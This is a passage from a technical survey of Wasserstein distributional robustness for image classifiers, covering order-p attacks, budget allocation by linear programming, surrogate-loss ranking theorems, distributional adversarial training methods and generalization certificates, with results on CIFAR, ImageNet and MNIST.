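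However, the table also shows that the order-2 attack is far from optimal. At order 2 and radius 4/255, the adversary can move a quarter of the images by 8/255 each, because 0.25 × 8² = 4². The pointwise attack at 8/255 found errors for 29.05% of the images. Using enough of those errors to cover 25% of the test set and leaving the other images unchanged lowers the accuracy to 59.59%, 5 points below what the gradient attack found. The gradient attack moves every correctly classified image that has a nonzero gradient, so it wastes budget on images that never become errors.

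### A fast estimate without an attack

The 50-step attacks took between 1 and 12 hours per run on a single graphics processor. Bai and colleagues therefore propose an estimate that needs only the loss and its gradient. Let A be the accuracy on the unperturbed data and A_ρ the robust accuracy. Let W and C be the average surrogate loss on the images that the network gets wrong and right. Suppose that turning a right answer into a wrong one raises the loss by W − C on average. A rise in the average loss from R(P) to R_ρ,p(P) can then account for only a limited share of new errors:

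$$A-A_\rho\ \le\ \frac{R_{\rho,p}(P)-R(P)}{W-C}+o(\rho).$$

Approximating the robust risk by its first-order expansion took 0.49 seconds for 100 images with a ResNet-18, compared with 175 seconds for AutoAttack.

The derivation assumes that, under any attack in the ball, the correctly classified images and the misclassified images each shift, as a group, by a distance negligible compared with ρ. Real classifiers are unlikely to satisfy this. If an adversary shifts every image by ρ and most of the predictions stay the same, both groups move by about ρ.

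The estimate still did well at small radii, staying below the networks' accuracy under pointwise attacks at 2/255 and 4/255. At 8/255 it exceeded that accuracy for some networks, which a true lower bound cannot do.

### Finding errors first and allocating the budget afterwards

Le and colleagues, in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, separate the search for errors from the allocation of the budget.

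Their search starts from each correctly classified image and considers the wrong labels with the highest scores (3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 10 for ImageNet). For each of these labels, it moves the image in steps of a quarter of the radius, in the direction that most increases the wrong label's score relative to the right one. It stops at the first misclassified position, or after 16 steps. If it finds a misclassified position, it halves the interval between that position and the last correct one 8 times to get a point just beyond the decision boundary. The closest misclassified point across these labels becomes the image's candidate. Candidates from other attacks can be added or used instead.

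The allocation is a linear program. Let Z_i be the set of candidate positions for image i, including its original position, and let w_{i,z} be the weight that moves from image i to position z. The program is

$$\max_{w\ge0}\ \sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{z\in Z_i}w_{i,z}\,\ell(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{z\in Z_i}w_{i,z}=\frac1n,\quad \sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{z\in Z_i}w_{i,z}\,\|z-x_i\|^p\le\rho^p.$$

With zero-one loss and one misclassified candidate per image, this is the knapsack problem, except that it uses the distances found by the search instead of the true distances. The search can only overestimate a distance, so the error rate it gives never exceeds the true robust error rate. At order ∞ there is no shared budget, and the attack moves each image to its worst candidate within distance ρ.

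### Results for CIFAR and ImageNet

Le and colleagues tested 18 networks in the maximum norm, at a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows the lowest accuracy that any of their searches gave for one ResNet-18 per data set. The CIFAR-10 network matches the one in the table by radius above, both in accuracy without attack and in accuracy under AutoAttack.

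| Data set | No attack | Order ∞ | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

AutoAttack supplied the candidates for the order-∞ column. The new search gave the lowest values at order 2 and, for CIFAR-10, at order 1. For the other two networks at order 1, the gradient attack of Bai and colleagues supplied better candidates, and the new search reached only 2.03% and 1.30%. This is probably because the new search's 16 steps of a quarter radius cannot reach an error more than four radii away, while an order-1 adversary can move some images much farther.

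In a rerun of the original gradient attack at order 2, the CIFAR-10 network kept 46.71% accuracy, close to the 46.58% that Bai and colleagues reported. Adding the same attack's results at four times the radius, refining all its errors by interval halving and solving the linear program lowered accuracy to 31.42%. Replacing the gradient attack with the new search lowered it further, to 25.19%. Most of the improvement therefore came from better use of errors that a known attack could already find.

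The mean accuracies with the new search are:

| Data set | Networks | Order 2 | Order 1 | Order 2, best other search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 29.52% | 17.97% | 33.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 9.08% | 2.80% | 13.53% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 17.71% | 8.84% | 24.49% |

Mean accuracy over all 18 networks is 22.4% at order 2 and 12.6% at order 1. One CIFAR-10 network was trained without a defence and has zero accuracy at both orders. Excluding that network, the CIFAR-10 means are 32.8% and 20.0%.

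Newer and larger networks withstand the attacks better, but they still lose more accuracy at lower orders. A wide residual network from 2024 classifies 93.68% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly without an attack, 73.82% at order ∞, 42.57% at order 2 and 28.53% at order 1. On ImageNet, a large transformer network from 2026 classifies 78.62% correctly without an attack, 60.02% at order ∞ and 16.41% at order 1.

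### How much the accuracies show

These accuracies are all upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the drop from 46.71% to 25.19% on a single network shows how loose such a bound can be. Neither paper gives a certificate, so the true robust accuracy could be even lower.

The definition of Bai and colleagues requires pixel values between 0 and 1. Le and colleagues define the input space as all of ℝⁿ, and their search has no step that keeps pixel values in that range. If their implementation has no such step either, some of the misclassified inputs it finds are not valid images, and the new attack could look stronger than it is.

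The accuracies fall from order ∞ to order 2 to order 1, as the theory predicts. With the linear program, accuracy cannot rise as the order falls, because Le and colleagues keep each search's candidates fixed across the orders and any plan that satisfies the constraint at a high order also satisfies it at a lower one. The linear program's results are therefore not an independent test of the predicted ordering. The experiments do measure the size of the drop, which depends on how the distances to error are distributed in real networks.

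The matching radius shows that a Wasserstein budget is effectively larger than a pointwise budget of the same radius. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the errors that the pointwise attack found at 8/255 need a radius of at most 4.3/255 at order 2 and 2.3/255 at order 1. Part of the drop from 55.54% to 25.19% at 8/255 therefore comes from the larger effective budget, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the network has a weakness that pointwise tests overlooked.

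The drop in accuracy does not require very large changes to the images either. The order-2 attack turns 59.4% of the test images into errors, so the root mean square move among those images is at most 8/255 divided by √0.594, or 10.4/255. At order 1, the mean move among the 71.7% that become errors is at most 11.2/255. The attack moves images close to the decision boundary by less than 8/255 and uses the remaining budget to move others somewhat farther than 8/255.

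The order can also change which network looks better. Under the attacks of Bai and colleagues at 8/255, the RobustBench network Chen2020Adversarial is more accurate than Engstrom2019Robustness at order ∞ (51.56% against 49.25%) but less accurate at order 2 (29.66% against 41.85%). The theory allows such reversals, but a weak attack can also produce them. In the order 2 tests by Le and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 is more accurate than another small network under the original gradient attack (46.71% against 44.26%) but less accurate under the stronger attack (25.19% against 25.96%).

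These experiments all use photographs. In *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, Monteiro and Loubes (2026) also apply order-2 Wasserstein distances to tabular data, including 48,842 records of people's incomes. They choose a new average for one feature, such as age, and find the closest data set with that average, which means shifting the feature equally in every record. They then track how often a model predicts a high income. This measures how the predictions respond to a chosen shift but does not search for the shift that causes the most errors, so it gives little information about the robust risk.

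### When a surrogate loss ranks classifiers in the wrong order

Cross-entropy wastes the attacker's budget, and Le and colleagues prove that it can also give the wrong ranking of classifiers when the robust risk is computed exactly. Their first theorem describes every loss that avoids this. For any fixed order p, a loss ranks all classifiers by their robust error rate, for every finite data set and every positive radius, if and only if it has the form

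$$\ell(x,y)=b_y+a\cdot\mathbf 1\{\text{the classifier gets }(x,y)\text{ wrong}\},\qquad a>0,$$

where b_y is a constant that may depend on the label.

A loss of this form works because the adversary cannot change labels. The constants therefore add the same amount to every classifier's risk, and the rest of the risk is a multiple of the robust error rate.

By the converse, a loss fails if it varies among correct answers. Suppose one classifier gets ten pictures right but gives the right label a probability of only 0.55 each time, so its average cross-entropy is 0.60. Another gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on nine pictures and 0.05 on the tenth, which it gets wrong, so its average cross-entropy is 0.31. The second classifier has the lower cross-entropy despite its error. To extend such examples to a positive radius, Le and colleagues place the data points far apart and keep each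 classifier's scores constant around each point, so that the adversary can change almost nothing. The hinge and logistic losses also vary among correct answers and fail for the same reason.

The second theorem applies to a class of losses that includes cross-entropy. For every order and every positive radius, there is a data set on which a classifier with a robust error rate arbitrarily close to 100% has a lower robust surrogate risk than a classifier with a robust error rate of zero.

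At order 2, robust cross-entropy and robust error can rank two classifiers differently even with only one data point and two classes. Classifier E gives the right label a probability of almost 1 everywhere except at a single position, 1.005ρ from the data point, where the two classes tie. A tie counts as an error and has a cross-entropy of log 2, or 0.693. With a budget of ρ, the adversary can move 99% of the weight there, so E has a robust error rate of 99% and a robust cross-entropy risk of 0.686. Classifier F gives the right label a probability of 0.501 everywhere, so it never makes an error, but its cross-entropy is 0.691 at every position. Its robust cross-entropy risk is therefore higher than E's.

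Both theorems cover all measurable scoring functions, including ones like E that change abruptly at a single point. They show that no guarantee exists for cross-entropy in general, but not how often it misranks trained networks. Le and colleagues illustrate such misranking with nine trained CIFAR-10 networks, comparing the ResNet-18 with each of the other eight. On the full test set, one of the eight had higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 at orders 1, 2 and ∞, so the two losses ranked the pair in opposite orders.

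They also used single test images as the whole reference distribution. For each pair of networks, they picked an image that one network misclassifies and the other gets right at every candidate position, but for which the first network has the lower cross-entropy. The network with the lower cross-entropy therefore has a 100% error rate, while the other has 0%. They selected these images to show this disagreement between the two losses. For each image, leaving it in place is an optimal attack for both networks and both losses, so the disagreement would also occur at radius zero.

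## Training networks against a Wasserstein ball

Attacks test a finished network. Training against a Wasserstein ball chooses the network's weights θ so that the robust risk on the training set is as low as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q:\ W_p(Q,P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

Training against a Wasserstein ball of radius 0 is ordinary training. At order ∞ it is standard adversarial training, in which a pointwise attack perturbs the training images and the network learns from the perturbed versions. The theory suggests that an intermediate radius gives a network whose clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) and accuracy under attack both fall between those from ordinary and adversarial training, but it doesn't suggest this for an intermediate order. At a fixed radius, an order-2 adversary is stronger than a pointwise one, so lowering the order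 from ∞ to 2 should take a network farther from ordinary training.

Pointwise tests also favour pointwise training. If every training method found its exact optimum, no network of the same architecture could have a lower pointwise risk on the training set than the one trained on pointwise attacks. If a network trained against a finite-order ball does better in a pointwise test, there must be another reason, such as how well its robustness carries over to new images or how well the algorithm solves the inner problem.

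### Fixing the price instead of the radius

In 2017, Sinha and colleagues made the problem manageable by fixing the price λ in the dual formula and giving up control of the radius. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{\ell_\theta(x',y)-\lambda\|x'-x\|^2\big\}\Big],$$

so each example has its own inner problem. For each example, the algorithm starts at the original image and takes 15 steps of gradient ascent on the loss minus the penalty. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed image and updates the weights. It can ignore how the worst position shifts when the weights change, because a small shift away from a maximum doesn't change the value to first order. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

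The inner problem becomes solvable when the penalty coefficient λ is large enough. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most L. The loss then curves upwards by at most L in any direction, while the penalty term curves downwards by 2λ. If 2λ > L, the penalized loss is strongly concave in the input, so it has a single peak and gradient ascent converges to it quickly.

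The one-dimensional loss 1 − cos x′ has L = 1. For a data point at 0 and λ = 0.6, the loss minus the penalty has its only peak at 0, so the adversary leaves the point there. At λ = 0.1, there are two equally high peaks at about ±2.6, where the loss minus the penalty is 1.18. Gradient ascent from 0 stays there because the gradient at 0 is zero, so it returns a value of 0.

ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient jumps, so they have no finite smoothness constant L. Sinha and colleagues therefore use exponential linear units (ELUs), a smooth alternative. They prove that if the transport penalty is large enough, their algorithm approaches a stationary point of the training objective at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Stopping the inner ascent early adds an error that stays fixed as the number of updates grows.

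The condition also limits the adversary. If g is the gradient norm of the loss at the original input, the peak is at most g/(2λ − L) from that input. With L = 100, λ = 100 and g = 1, the adversary can move the input by at most 0.01. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that this defeats the purpose of the method for neural networks, because L is usually so large that any λ above the threshold keeps the perturbed examples close to the originals. The guaranteed version of the method therefore covers only risks close to the average loss used in ordinary training.

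### Where fixed-price training won and lost

Sinha and colleagues first trained very small networks on points in the plane, labelled by whether they lay inside or outside a circle, with a gap between the classes. About 70% of the points were inside, so an adversary gains most by pushing inner points outwards. Their method moved the decision boundary farther out than ordinary training or one-step adversarial training did. The boundary was nearly circular with ELUs but remained lopsided with ReLUs.

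On the MNIST handwritten digits, they set λ to about 0.37, at which the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. They then measured the radius the adversary reached against their trained network and used it as ε for three pointwise methods with the Euclidean norm. All the networks, including one trained in the ordinary way, had a clean accuracy of at least 99%. The network trained with fixed λ made the fewest errors under projected gradient attacks in both the Euclidean and the maximum norm.

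The advantage shrank at larger budgets. When the transport penalty was halved, the methods differed less, and the inner problem was no longer strongly concave for over 10% of the images. Sinha and colleagues also compared the fixed-penalty network with pointwise networks trained against maximum-norm attacks. At a large training budget, the fixed-penalty network did better on clean images and against small attacks, but worse against large attacks, especially in the maximum norm.

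One would expect a network between ordinary and adversarial training to have lower clean error and less resistance to strong attacks than an adversarially trained one, as this network does. But the adversary with a fixed transport penalty used the Euclidean norm, while the methods compared with it used the maximum norm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Wasserstein ball. The experiments also used only a simple data set, and stronger attacks have since replaced those tested.

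Fixing the penalty λ also doesn't fix the radius. For small moves, the adversary's best distance for an input with gradient norm g is g/(2λ), so the radius is the root mean square of the gradient norms divided by 2λ. If training halves the gradients, it also halves the radius at the same λ. Two networks trained with the same λ can therefore have trained against balls of very different sizes.

A test in reinforcement learning measured robustness to a change that no pointwise bound describes. An agent learns to balance a pole on a cart for up to 400 steps. During training, an adversary can replace each new state with a worse one nearby, at a price. Sinha and colleagues then changed the physics:

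| Environment | Ordinary agent, steps | Robust agent, steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These are large gains with no loss in the original environment. The agent stored its values in a table instead of a network. It was compared only with an agent that had no robust training, so the result doesn't show whether a pointwise adversary would have done as well.

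### Dividing a fixed radius among the training images

Staib and Jegelka (2017) keep the radius fixed and store a separate budget for each training image, initially 0.1 in the maximum norm. For each minibatch, the algorithm pools the budgets of its images and searches for the worst joint perturbation within that pool. Each image's new budget is the distance it moved. Budget can pass between images only when they appear in the same minibatch, and the total never exceeds the limit for the whole training set.

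A one-step version uses the formula from the first-order expansion and moves each image by a distance proportional to g^{1/(p−1)}, where g is the image's gradient norm and p is the order. If one image's gradient norm is 64 times another's, the first image moves 64 times as far as the second at order 2, 8 times as far at order 3, 4 times as far at order 4 and twice as far at order 7.

Staib and Jegelka trained MNIST networks at these four orders. As the order rose, the individual images' budgets concentrated around 0.1, and the networks' error under a pointwise attack approached that of one-step adversarial training. This is direct evidence that the order affects training as the theorems predict, at least on MNIST.

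However, the network trained with iterative pointwise attacks had the lowest error under such attacks. Even one-step adversarial training was competitive with the iterative distributional method, and the one-step distributional method roughly matched fixed-penalty training. The ranking was the same under Euclidean-norm attacks, although only fixed-penalty training had used that norm.

Staib and Jegelka suggest that either their algorithms didn't reach the optimum or the networks lost some pointwise robustness in exchange for robustness to the stronger adversary. In theory, the second effect occurs when training is exact. The tests didn't include an attack with a shared budget, which could have shown whether the networks had gained that robustness.

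The comparison also put fixed-penalty training at a disadvantage. The best of the nine penalties Staib and Jegelka tried was 0.001, over 300 times lower than the 0.37 that Sinha and colleagues used with a similar network. At 0.001 the inner problem was almost certainly not concave, so the method's guarantees didn't apply, and the result shows how it performs as a heuristic at a large radius. The one-step distributional method was unstable in training and had poor clean accuracy when the minibatches were small.

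### Standard adversarial training as a special case

By 2022, according to Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, neither of the 2017 methods had outperformed standard adversarial training. Their framework covers three standard methods, all of which search for a perturbed image x′ near the original x:

- PGD-AT adds the cross-entropy at x′ to the cross-entropy at x.
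- TRADES adds a penalty for the difference between the network's predictions at x′ and x, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.
- MART weights that penalty by one minus the probability that the network gives the right label at x, so uncertain images count more.

Bui and colleagues express these losses with one transport cost by representing each data point as a triple (x, x, y) and letting the adversary move only the first copy of the image. The loss can then compare the moved copy with the original.

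Their main theorem uses a cost that equals the distance moved up to ε and is infinite beyond it. The adversary's average cost can be at most ε. Since no permitted move costs more than ε, the adversary can move every image to its worst position within ε, and the problem is exactly the pointwise one. The theorem therefore recovers standard adversarial training by capping every movement, as order ∞ does. It doesn't cover costs without the cap.

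In practice, Bui and colleagues replace the infinite transport cost with a finite one that rises steeply beyond ε, where its slope is 1/τ times the slope below ε. After each minibatch, the algorithm raises the penalty λ if the average transport cost exceeded ε and lowers it otherwise. The method therefore targets a set transport budget, ε, unlike training with a fixed λ.

The parameter τ moves the adversary from the hard cap of pointwise training, when τ is close to 0, to an ordinary order-1 budget with no cap, when τ = 1. On CIFAR-10, very small values of τ hardly improved robustness, and clean accuracy fell to 68.7% at τ = 1. Removing the cap took the network farther from ordinary training, as the ordering of the risks suggests. Bui and colleagues chose a τ of about 0.016, which makes movement beyond ε cost about 64 times as much as movement within it.

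The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm bound of 8/255. AWP-AT is a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights.

| Network | Method | Clean accuracy, standard → distributional | Accuracy under AutoAttack, standard → distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 86.4% → 86.4% | 42.5% → 44.8% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 80.8% → 84.4% | 49.1% → 49.9% |
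| ResNet-18 | MART | 81.9% → 80.1% | 48.2% → 49.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | PGD-AT | 84.93% → 84.60% | 52.12% → 52.98% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 85.70% → 84.93% | 53.82% → 54.45% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AWP-AT | 85.57% → 85.51% | 53.91% → 54.40% |

Accuracy under attack improved in all six comparisons, but mostly by less than one percentage point. The ResNet-18 figures under AutoAttack come from 1,000 test images, so each has a standard error of about 1.6 points. On the full test set, the larger network gained between 0.5 and 0.9 points.

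The gains on MNIST look much larger. When a projected gradient attack used a bound of 0.4 instead of the 0.3 used in training, the standard TRADES network kept 0.6% accuracy and the distributional version kept 94.5%. But this attack can miss errors. At 0.3, the distributional TRADES network kept 96.9% accuracy under the projected gradient attack and 92.2% under AutoAttack, which was run on a sample of the test images. Bui and colleagues report no AutoAttack results for the larger bounds on MNIST.

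The gains probably do not come from sharing a budget across images. At the end of training with the distributional version of PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, 77.9% of the pixel changes exceeded the bound, none by more than 10%. Under standard PGD-AT, no pixel change exceeded the bound. An order-2 adversary without a cap could move a quarter of the images by twice the bound. The adversary in this training was therefore almost pointwise, with a soft and slightly larger bound.

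A larger bound doesn't explain the gain by itself. Under a projected gradient attack, standard PGD-AT reached 46.0% accuracy when trained with the usual bound of about 0.031, 46.7% with 0.034 and 44.9% with 0.037. The distributional version reached 48.9%. Bui and colleagues attribute the difference to the soft bound, which lets the search find better local optima. If so, the improvement comes from the inner optimizer. Their tests used only pointwise attacks, so they don't measure accuracy under a shared budget.

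### Fine-tuning against an order-2 attack

In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) train networks with the TRADES objective, letting the adversary move the images within an order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius 8/255, with distances between images measured in the maximum norm. They reject a fixed penalty on moving the images because it may be optimal for some radius but not close to optimal for the chosen one. They tested the trained networks with both order-2 and pointwise attacks.

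The attack uses the rectified loss from their 2023 paper, while the weight update uses cross-entropy. The rectified loss is flat on misclassified images, so its gradient can't help the network correct them.

Each training step handles only a small batch, but the radius applies to the whole training set. Bai and colleagues therefore give each batch B its own radius:

$$\rho_B=\rho\,\frac{\Upsilon_B}{\Upsilon}.$$

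Here Υ is the root mean square of the gradient norms over the whole training set, estimated from a random 10% of it, and Υ_B is the same quantity for the batch. Batches where the loss is steeper get more of the budget. If the network stayed fixed, the mean of ρ_B² over all batches would equal ρ², as the order-2 budget requires.

Training from scratch against both kinds of attack would need far more computation, so Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five networks that others had already trained against pointwise attacks. They used 40,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images for at most 20 epochs (passes through the data) and kept 10,000 for choosing the best epoch. They tried eight configurations per network, and the table gives the best of them:

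| Network | Extra data in original training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, order ∞ | Accuracy, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 2019 | None | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| 2024 network | None | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| 2020 network | Other photographs | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| 2023 network, first | 20 million synthetic images | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
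| 2023 network, second | 20 million synthetic images | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

Order-2 accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell for all five networks, which matches the prediction that an order-2 adversary at the same radius takes a network farther from ordinary training. Pointwise accuracy rose for the two networks trained only on the original data but fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the other three, so more order-2 robustness doesn't always come with more pointwise robustness. Bai and colleagues attribute the falls in pointwise accuracy to fine-tuning on only the original images.

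The attacks in these tests were fairly weak. The TRADES network kept 57.05% accuracy under the 20-step pointwise attack, but Bui and colleagues list 53.08% under AutoAttack for a network with the same clean accuracy. At order 2, the test used the same gradient attack as the training, and Le and colleagues showed that this kind of attack misses many errors. Part of the gain from fine-tuning could therefore be resistance to that particular attack. The tests also compared each network only with itself before fine-tuning, not with networks fine-tuned for as long on pointwise attacks, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from additional training alone.

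Training data matter at least as much as the choice of adversary. After fine-tuning, the 2024 network had an order-2 accuracy of 53.42%, about the same as the 53.16% the first 2023 network had before any distributional training. The 2023 network was nearly 7 points more accurate on clean images and nearly 9 points more accurate under the pointwise attack. Networks trained on pointwise attacks with synthetic data also far exceed the pointwise accuracy that Bui and colleagues reported in 2022.

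### Better solutions to the inner problem

When the transport penalty is low enough to allow a powerful adversary, the inner problem has many local maxima, and gradient ascent from the original image may reach the wrong one. In their September 2026 paper, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues improve the search by treating the adversary as a single transport map T that sends every original image to its perturbed version. For the squared Euclidean cost, they prove that an optimal map is cyclically monotone, which means that swapping destinations among the images cannot reduce the total squared distance.

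Suppose two points with the same label lie at 0 and 10 on a line, and the adversary moves them to 13 and 1. The transport cost, measured as mean squared distance, is 125. Swapping the destinations reduces it to 5 without changing the loss. The adversary's objective subtracts λ times the transport cost, so the original map falls at least 120λ short of the best value. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that, in general, the shortfall is at least λ times the excess transport cost.

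With data on a line and small enough steps, separate gradient ascent for each point never produces such crossings. In two dimensions it can, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues construct an example with two peaks in which this happens. They propose two remedies:

- Multi-start particle ascent runs gradient ascent on a batch of images in parallel, reassigns the end points among the images at the lowest total cost, and repeats.
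- The other method trains a second neural network to act as the adversary. Its map is the gradient of a function that is convex in the input, and every such gradient is cyclically monotone.

Cyclical monotonicity is necessary but not sufficient for a map to be optimal. For example, a map that leaves every image unchanged is cyclically monotone but is not an attack.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 and on control tasks with uncertain physical parameters, the convex-function method gave the strongest overall robustness. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues claim in their abstract that both methods consistently outperform standard adversarial training and the best existing methods, but in the introduction they call multi-start ascent only "competitive" with earlier distributionally robust methods. They leave out the additional regularization that leading robust networks use, so their results aren't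 directly comparable with the top of the RobustBench ranking. They also fix the transport penalty, so the radius again depends on the trained network.

Entropic surrogates avoid the search for a peak altogether. They replace the supremum for each image by a smooth average over random positions u around it:

$$\kappa\log\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\ell_\theta(u,y)-\lambda\|u-x\|^2}{\kappa}\Big)\Big].$$

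The exponential gives most weight to the positions where the loss minus the penalty is highest. As κ falls to 0, the result approaches the supremum over all positions that u can reach. It never exceeds that supremum, so for a given penalty weight it can understate the adversary's best value and gives no certificate. Images have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so few random positions land near the worst one, and a reliable estimate can need very many samples.

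Better inner optimization could explain much of the gain in the 2022 and 2026 papers. Separating its effect from that of the ball would require training a pointwise network and an order-2 network with equally good inner optimizers, then attacking each network with both kinds of budget.

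## What a bound on the robust risk guarantees for new and shifted data

By definition, a classifier whose robust error rate at radius ρ is at most 8% has an expected error rate of at most 8% on every population within Wasserstein distance ρ of the reference distribution. Proving such a bound requires a certificate, since an attack gives only a lower bound on the robust error rate.

The guarantee applies to the average over a whole population. A classifier whose error rate is bounded at 8% can still get every answer wrong for a group that makes up 8% of the inputs, such as the patients of one small hospital. The guarantee also depends on how far the new population is from the reference, which someone has to measure or assume, using the same order and ground norm as the certificate.

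The order of the Wasserstein distance determines which changes a radius covers. Suppose a faulty scanner returns an all-black picture for 1% of handwritten digits. Sinha and colleagues report that MNIST pictures have an average Euclidean length of 9.21, which is their average distance from an all-black picture. The fault therefore moves the distribution by at most about 0.09 at order 1 and by about 0.9 at order 2. At order ∞ the distance is several units, because some digits have to be changed to all black. An order-1 certificate at radius 0.1 covers this fault, but a pointwise certificate at a small ε doesn't.

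Because labels stay fixed, no radius covers a change in how common each class is, but a separate certificate for each class handles such changes. If the robust error rate is at most 5% for class A and 20% for class B, the bound for a mixture is the average of the two, weighted by the class proportions. That is 12.5% when the classes are equally common and 18.5% when B makes up 90% of the inputs.

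### The distance between a sample and its source

The reference distribution P is usually a finite sample from an unknown distribution P*, so a bound for P does not automatically hold for P*. The simplest way to extend it is the triangle inequality. If sampling error puts P within ε of P*, and an adversary moves P* by at most ρ to reach Q, then Q lies within ε + ρ of P. The expected loss under Q is then at most the robust risk of the sample at radius ε + ρ.

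Bai and colleagues use this argument to predict test accuracy from training data. With some probability, the training set and the test set each lie within ε of P*, and so within 2ε of each other. The test accuracy is then at least the robust accuracy of the training set at radius 2ε. Bai and colleagues replace this robust accuracy with their fast estimate, which adds an error negligible relative to ε.

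The difficulty is that ε is enormous for images. For N samples in n dimensions, Bai and colleagues cite a bound on the expected distance of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[W_p(P,P^*)\big]\le K N^{-1/n},$$

where K depends on p and n. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, so N^(−1/n) is 0.9965. Reducing it to 0.5 would take 2^3072 images, a number with 925 digits.

The slow rate comes partly from the data's high dimension, not only from the proof. If pictures were spread evenly over all possible colour values, almost every new picture would be more than 0.49 from the nearest of the 50,000 training pictures in the maximum norm. Any transport plan from P* to the sample would then have to move nearly all its mass at least that far, which is over 15 times the usual attack bound of 8/255. Real photographs occupy only a small part of the space, so they may behave like data with fewer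 dimensions. But even with 30 dimensions, N^(−1/n) would be 0.70.

### Guarantees that avoid the dimension

For the guarantee to hold, the expected loss under P* only has to be no higher than the robust risk of the sample. This can happen at a much smaller radius than the ball would need to contain P*. For a fixed model with a bounded loss, the average loss over n samples differs from the expected loss by order 1/√n, whatever the input dimension. At a small radius ρ, the robust risk exceeds the average loss by about ρ times the gradient penalty, so a radius of order 1/√n can make up for the sampling error.

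Turning this idea into a theorem takes more work because training selects a model after seeing the data, so the guarantee must hold for every model that training could have selected. Bai and colleagues credit Gao with a dimension-free guarantee for losses with a bounded slope and reference distributions with light tails, where extremely distant inputs are very rare. The regression bounds of Stefansson and colleagues rely on a radius of this kind.

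A radius that shrinks as the data set grows protects against overfitting but not against an attacker whose strength stays the same. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, keep the radius fixed and compare the lowest robust risk that a family of models can achieve on the sample with the lowest it can achieve on P*. For every η > 0, the probability that one exceeds the other by more than 2D_n + η, in a given direction, is at most

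$$\exp\!\big(-2n\eta^2/\beta^2\big).$$

Here β is an upper bound on the loss and D_n measures how varied the losses of the models in the family are. With 50,000 samples, η is about 0.007β at 99% confidence. Under suitable assumptions, D_n tends to zero as n grows.

Birrell and Shen also prove that the model with the lowest robust risk on the sample is nearly the best one for P*. Their theorems cover the soft bounds of Bui and colleagues, in which an adversary may exceed ε but incurs a penalty. For classification, they also cover an adversary who both moves inputs and gives more weight to the difficult ones. Earlier guarantees of this type covered only Wasserstein distances.

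The theorems require the loss to be bounded and to have a bounded slope in the input, so they apply to surrogate losses but not to the error rate. They also concern the exact minimizer, which nobody can compute for a deep network, where D_n may also be large.

### The certificate from a fixed price

Sinha and colleagues derive a certificate for trained networks from the dual formula. For any price λ, the formula bounds the robust risk of P* by the price times the budget plus the average penalized loss under P*. Replacing the last average with its value on the sample adds a sampling term s_n:

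$$R_{\rho,2}(P^*)\le \lambda\rho^2+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{\ell(x',y)-\lambda\|x'-x\|^2\big\}\Big]+s_n.$$

With high probability, the bound holds for all network weights, radii and transport penalties at once. The input dimension doesn't appear as an exponent because the Wasserstein ball is centered on P* itself, and the sample is used only to estimate an average.

Without the sampling term, the certificate is exact at one radius. With penalty weight λ, the adversary moves each input to the position where the penalized loss is highest. Let ρ̂ be the root mean square distance of these moves. At radius ρ̂, the term λρ̂² cancels the average penalty and leaves the average loss at the new positions, which equals the sample's robust risk at ρ̂. When robust risk is plotted against squared radius, the certificate at other radii lies on the straight line that touches the curve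 at ρ̂².

In the ten-point example, the price 0.04 was optimal for order 2 and radius 2. Keeping that price at other radii gives:

| Radius | Certificate at price 0.04 | Exact robust error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 72% | 72% |
| 3 | 92% | 88.3% |
| 4 | 120% | 100% |

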